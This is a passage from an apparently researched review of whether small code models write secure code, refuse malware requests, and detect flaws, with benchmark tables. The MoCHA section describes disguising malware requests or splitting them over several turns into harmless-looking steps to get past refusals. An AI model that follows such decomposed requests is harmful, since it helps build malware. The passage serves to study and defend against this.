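| 6.1 billion | 70.3% | 72.6% | 80.4% |

With a relevant example, the smallest model wrote secure code more often than the largest did without one. One example used `safe_join`, a function that keeps a file path inside a given folder, and the model then used it in its own program. Random examples also helped the smallest model, so part of its gain may have come from seeing secure code of any kind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more parameters improve security, but with a relevant example the 2.7-billion-parameter model did worse than the smallest. The examples came from a collection that covered the same weaknesses as the test, so a relevant example often supplied much of the answer.

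Describing the weakness improved security less than showing a program that avoids it. When He et al. added a general request for secure code, the share of secure programs rose from 54.7% to 56.8% for Mistral-Instruct-7B and from 63.1% to 64.9% for CodeLlama-Instruct-7B. With a request that named and described the specific weakness, the shares were 57.4% and 70.6%. These models may not have learned the defence, or may have learned it but been unable to connect it with the description. In the BRACE experiments, by contrast, naming the relevant weaknesses was nearly enough for newer models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The tests were different, but newer training may have given models of a similar size more of the necessary knowledge.

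Kobza, Černý and colleagues (2026) trained AlquistCoder, a more recent small security model with 3.8 billion parameters. They started from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and used supervised fine-tuning and preference training on synthetic data. The data included secure programs and refusals of malicious requests, generated from descriptions of weaknesses and attacks. The trained model produced fewer vulnerable patterns, and gave less help with malicious requests, than its base model and some models of similar or larger size. It remained competitive at ordinary programming for its size. The security result comes from static detection, so it has the same limitation as SafeCoder's.

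### Refusing malicious requests

Refusal is another way to study capacity, because the model doesn't have to write a working defence. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code models refuse to help with malware such as keyloggers and ransomware. Some requests were disguised, and others were split over several turns into harmless-looking steps, such as listing the folders in a directory and then deleting directories.

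The models were trained on about 10,000 malicious prompts mixed with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks, using LoRA with rank 32. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder. The refusal rate is the average of two tests, one of them on a type of malware left out of the training data. The coding score is the average share of problems solved on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of ordinary programming problems.

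| Parameters | Refusals before | Refusals after | Coding before | Coding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 46.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 14.3% | 31.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion | 32.0% | 61.0% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| 7 billion | 34.5% | 53.5% | 76.0% | 74.2% |
| 14 billion | 49.0% | 79.8% | 80.1% | 79.3% |

All five models learned to refuse more often. Larger models usually refused more both before and after training, but the 3-billion-parameter model overtook the 7-billion-parameter model. The smallest model lost the most coding ability, 3.9 points, but the smallest models in the two other families that Zhou and colleagues trained each lost less than a point. For example, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's refusal rate rose from 3.8% to 35.0%, while its coding score fell by half a point.

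Before fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen model already refused all the coding requests from AdvBench, whose harmful intent is plain. It had trouble recognising harmful intent that was disguised or spread over a conversation. Even the 14-billion-parameter model, before fine-tuning, had a refusal rate 54 percentage points lower for requests split over several turns than for those made in one. These results fit a limit on computation better than a limit on storage, since the model has to recognise that several harmless requests add up to one harmful plan. But the experiment can't separate the two, because larger models have more capacity for both. The larger models also had more trainable parameters at the same LoRA rank.

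The coding scores show that the trained models did not start refusing ordinary programming tasks, but they don't show whether the models refuse legitimate security work, such as writing a harmless test for a vulnerability.

### Talking about security without implementing it

In *Décalage* (November 2026), Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues looked at what a security reminder changes in very small models. They gave 166 sections of public software requirements, for projects such as a password manager and a web store, to four code models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model planned up to five C++ functions per section, then wrote a few steps of reasoning followed by the code for each function. The models did this once with a general prompt and once with a prompt that asked for secure, defensive code.

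The reminder raised the share of reasoning steps about matters such as validation, memory and threats from 7.1% to 18.1%. The rise was about as large for requirements that had little to do with security as for those that did, although the data do not rule out a moderate difference. The models seem to have become more cautious in general instead of working out the risks of each task.

The code changed less. Mahmud and colleagues looked for checks, such as a test for an empty value or a size limit, by searching each function for typical patterns.

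| Functions with some code and some reasoning | General prompt | Security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a recognisable check | 22.9% | 39.2% |
| Share with a check if the reasoning mentioned one | 33.5% | 49.9% |
| Share with a check if the reasoning mentioned none | 12.9% | 16.7% |

Under the security prompt, half the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check still had no check that the search could find. In one example, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B had to write a function that validated the content of a web page. In its reasoning, the model mentioned parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries to do this. But the function it wrote contained only comments and a line that returned "true", so it would have accepted any page.

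The increase in checks still shows that the models could write more of them than they normally did. Most of the increase came from a higher rate of checks, both in functions where the written reasoning mentioned checks and in functions where it didn't. Mentions rose from 49% to 68% of functions, but this alone would have raised the share of functions with a check only to about 27%, 12 points below the actual share. The written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to how the reminder affected the code.

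More checks don't necessarily mean more security, because the search could not show whether a check was the right one or worked. About 28% of the functions were stubs, meaning they were empty or did nothing useful, and the reminder did not reduce this share. Depending on the model and the prompt, only 1% to 22% of the sections produced a file that compiled.

The set-up probably made the models look worse than they would on self-contained tasks. A requirements document doesn't define the data types a program needs, and the models often used types they had never declared. For Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, undeclared names caused the first error in about 70% of the files that failed to compile. Two rounds of compiler feedback helped three of the models, but more than 80% of the sections remained unusable.

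Within the Qwen family, the larger model was better at turning reasoning into code. Under the security prompt, when the reasoning mentioned a check, the 3-billion-parameter model's code contained one 54.7% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. More reasoning alone did not help. DeepCoder 1.5B, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, produced the fewest usable sections, mostly because its output was malformed or had syntax errors.

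### Reporting a flaw and finding one

A small model can appear to learn security analysis when it has only learned to report a given answer. In *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters to explain flaws in C and C++ functions. Each explanation had to follow a fixed format that identified the lines involved, named the weakness and ended with a verdict of vulnerable or safe. After training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave the correct verdict for 96.6% of the test functions, up from 4.8%.

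But the prompt already contained the verdict, along with the weakness and the evidence for it. Before training, the model seldom stated a verdict in the required format. When Akhond and colleagues accepted a verdict in any form, 150 of the 355 answers contained one, and 148 of those were correct. After training, the model's only errors were 12 answers with no verdict at all. It had learned to repeat the verdict it was given rather than to reach one itself.

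Of the 335 safe examples linked to findings from a static analyser, 306 contained exactly the same code as a vulnerable example, so the model had to rely on the information in the prompt to choose between the labels. Akhond and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how well models use evidence, not whether they can detect flaws.

The training did help the Qwen model cite the lines that the analyser had identified. It cited 87.5% of them, up from 60.0%, and no others, so a small model could help explain another tool's findings. The benefit varied a good deal between models of similar size. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B reached 78.9% on the verdicts, while StarCoder2-7B reached only 43.7%, again because it omitted verdicts, not because it got them wrong.

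Akhond and colleagues also tried the trained model on five vulnerable functions from the Linux kernel that the analyser had not flagged. The model called all five vulnerable and named the right weakness each time. This is a more promising sign that it can detect vulnerabilities, but the test included no safe functions, so it can't show how often the model would wrongly flag safe code.

### Does a larger model write more secure code?

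Veracode's July 2026 figures suggest that model size hardly matters. Models with more than 100 billion parameters passed 53% of its security tests on average, while medium-sized and small ones each passed 51%. Veracode concludes that size has no effect, but it has a commercial interest in saying so, because customers who can't get secure code by choosing a better model have more reason to buy its scanning tools.

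Other differences in Veracode's results are much larger. Models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection (Veracode, *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*) and 15% of those for cross-site scripting (Veracode, *2026 GenAI Report Infographic*). The pass rate was 63% for Python and 30% for Java. A smaller model can also do as well as a larger one. In an earlier round, GPT-5 Mini scored 72% and GPT-5 scored 70% (Veracode, 2025).

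But the averages by size are weak evidence. Veracode's announcement doesn't define a small model, and the groups may differ in age and training as well as size. The overall pass rate of 56% also falls outside the range of the three averages, so they can't all come from the same set of results. Veracode reports that nearly all the code compiled, but not whether it did what the task required, so these figures would miss small models' failures to complete the task.

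*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* tests function and security together. For five of the families, it compares flagship models with compact ones from the same generation, sampling 100 programs for each CWEval task. It measures the gap between how often a model's code works and how often it is both working and secure. If a compact model has a wider gap than its flagship, more of its programs work but are insecure, which bugs alone can't explain.

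The developers have published the model sizes for five of these pairs. The last two columns give the compact model's gap minus the flagship's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the compact model did worse.

| Compact model | Flagship | 1 attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 30 billion | 235 billion | +1.0 | +9.8* |
| Qwen 3 Coder, 30 billion | 480 billion | −2.9 | −1.0 |
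| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 397 billion | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash, 30 billion | 355 billion | +1.9 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | +5.9* | +4.2 |

\* Statistically significant.

Of the 22 comparisons, including those of models from Google and OpenAI, 13 showed no significant difference. The compact model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine. In the ninth, which allowed one attempt, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compact models are therefore sometimes less secure.

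Interpreting the gap between a model's rates of working and secure code requires knowing how often its code works. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote working programs almost as often as its flagship, but fewer of them were secure. GLM 4.7 Flash had about the same gap as its flagship only because its rates of working and secure code were lower by similar amounts, so it was worse at programming in general but not at security in particular.

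With 50 attempts, the gap measures how often a model can solve a task but never solves it securely. This happened nearly 10 percentage points more often with the compact Qwen 3 than with its flagship, so some secure solutions were probably out of the compact model's practical reach. Two generations later, the difference had disappeared even though the newer compact model was slightly smaller, so training had evidently made up for whatever the earlier one lacked.

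Computation may have helped as well. The compact Qwen 3 uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, whereas Qwen 3.5 27B apparently uses all 27 billion, more than the 17 billion that the Qwen 3.5 flagship uses. The newest pair therefore suggests that a model with far fewer total parameters can perform about as well as a larger one if it does at least as much computation per token. Size may still matter. None of the compact models whose sizes are public had fewer than 27 billion parameters in total, so these comparisons don't show what happens at 1 to 7 billion.

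Large size does not solve the problem either. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., October 2026) tested six frontier coding agents on 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, ranging from completing a function to building a repository's source code from scratch. The agents wrote working code for 74–91% of the tasks, but even the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

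### Which limit matters most

Missing knowledge explains some of the failures of small models. StarCoder-1B needed Java examples before it could extract a zip file safely, and CodeGen's code became more secure when the prompt contained a suitable program. CodeLlama-13B's low score on KAUGE's questions also suggests missing knowledge. But a few examples can often supply the knowledge, which would be surprising if the models were too small to store it.

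Knowing when a defence applies is probably harder for small models. In the BRACE experiments, they were much worse than Gemma-4-31B at predicting which weakness a task involved. The very small models in *Décalage* also became more cautious, but not noticeably more so on the riskier requirements. Weak data-flow reasoning may contribute on larger programs, but the log injection results show that models can overlook a threat even when there is almost no data flow to follow. Reminding a model to write secure code is of limited use if it can't tell what needs securing.

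For many models with up to 7 billion parameters, though, the bigger obstacle is writing code that works. Without security training, CodeLlama-7B passed 42.5% of CWEval's functional tests, so its combined score for function and security could not have been higher than that. The combined score was 19.0%, so the model lost more to broken code than to insecure code. The reverse is true of Claude Fable 5, whose code worked but was insecure on at least 48% of the tasks in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

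Security training can make this obstacle worse, as SafeCoder did for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. But the model's size doesn't make this loss unavoidable, because the same model wrote more code that was both working and secure when trained with SRCode. At 7 billion parameters, part of what looks like a capacity limit is therefore due to the training method.
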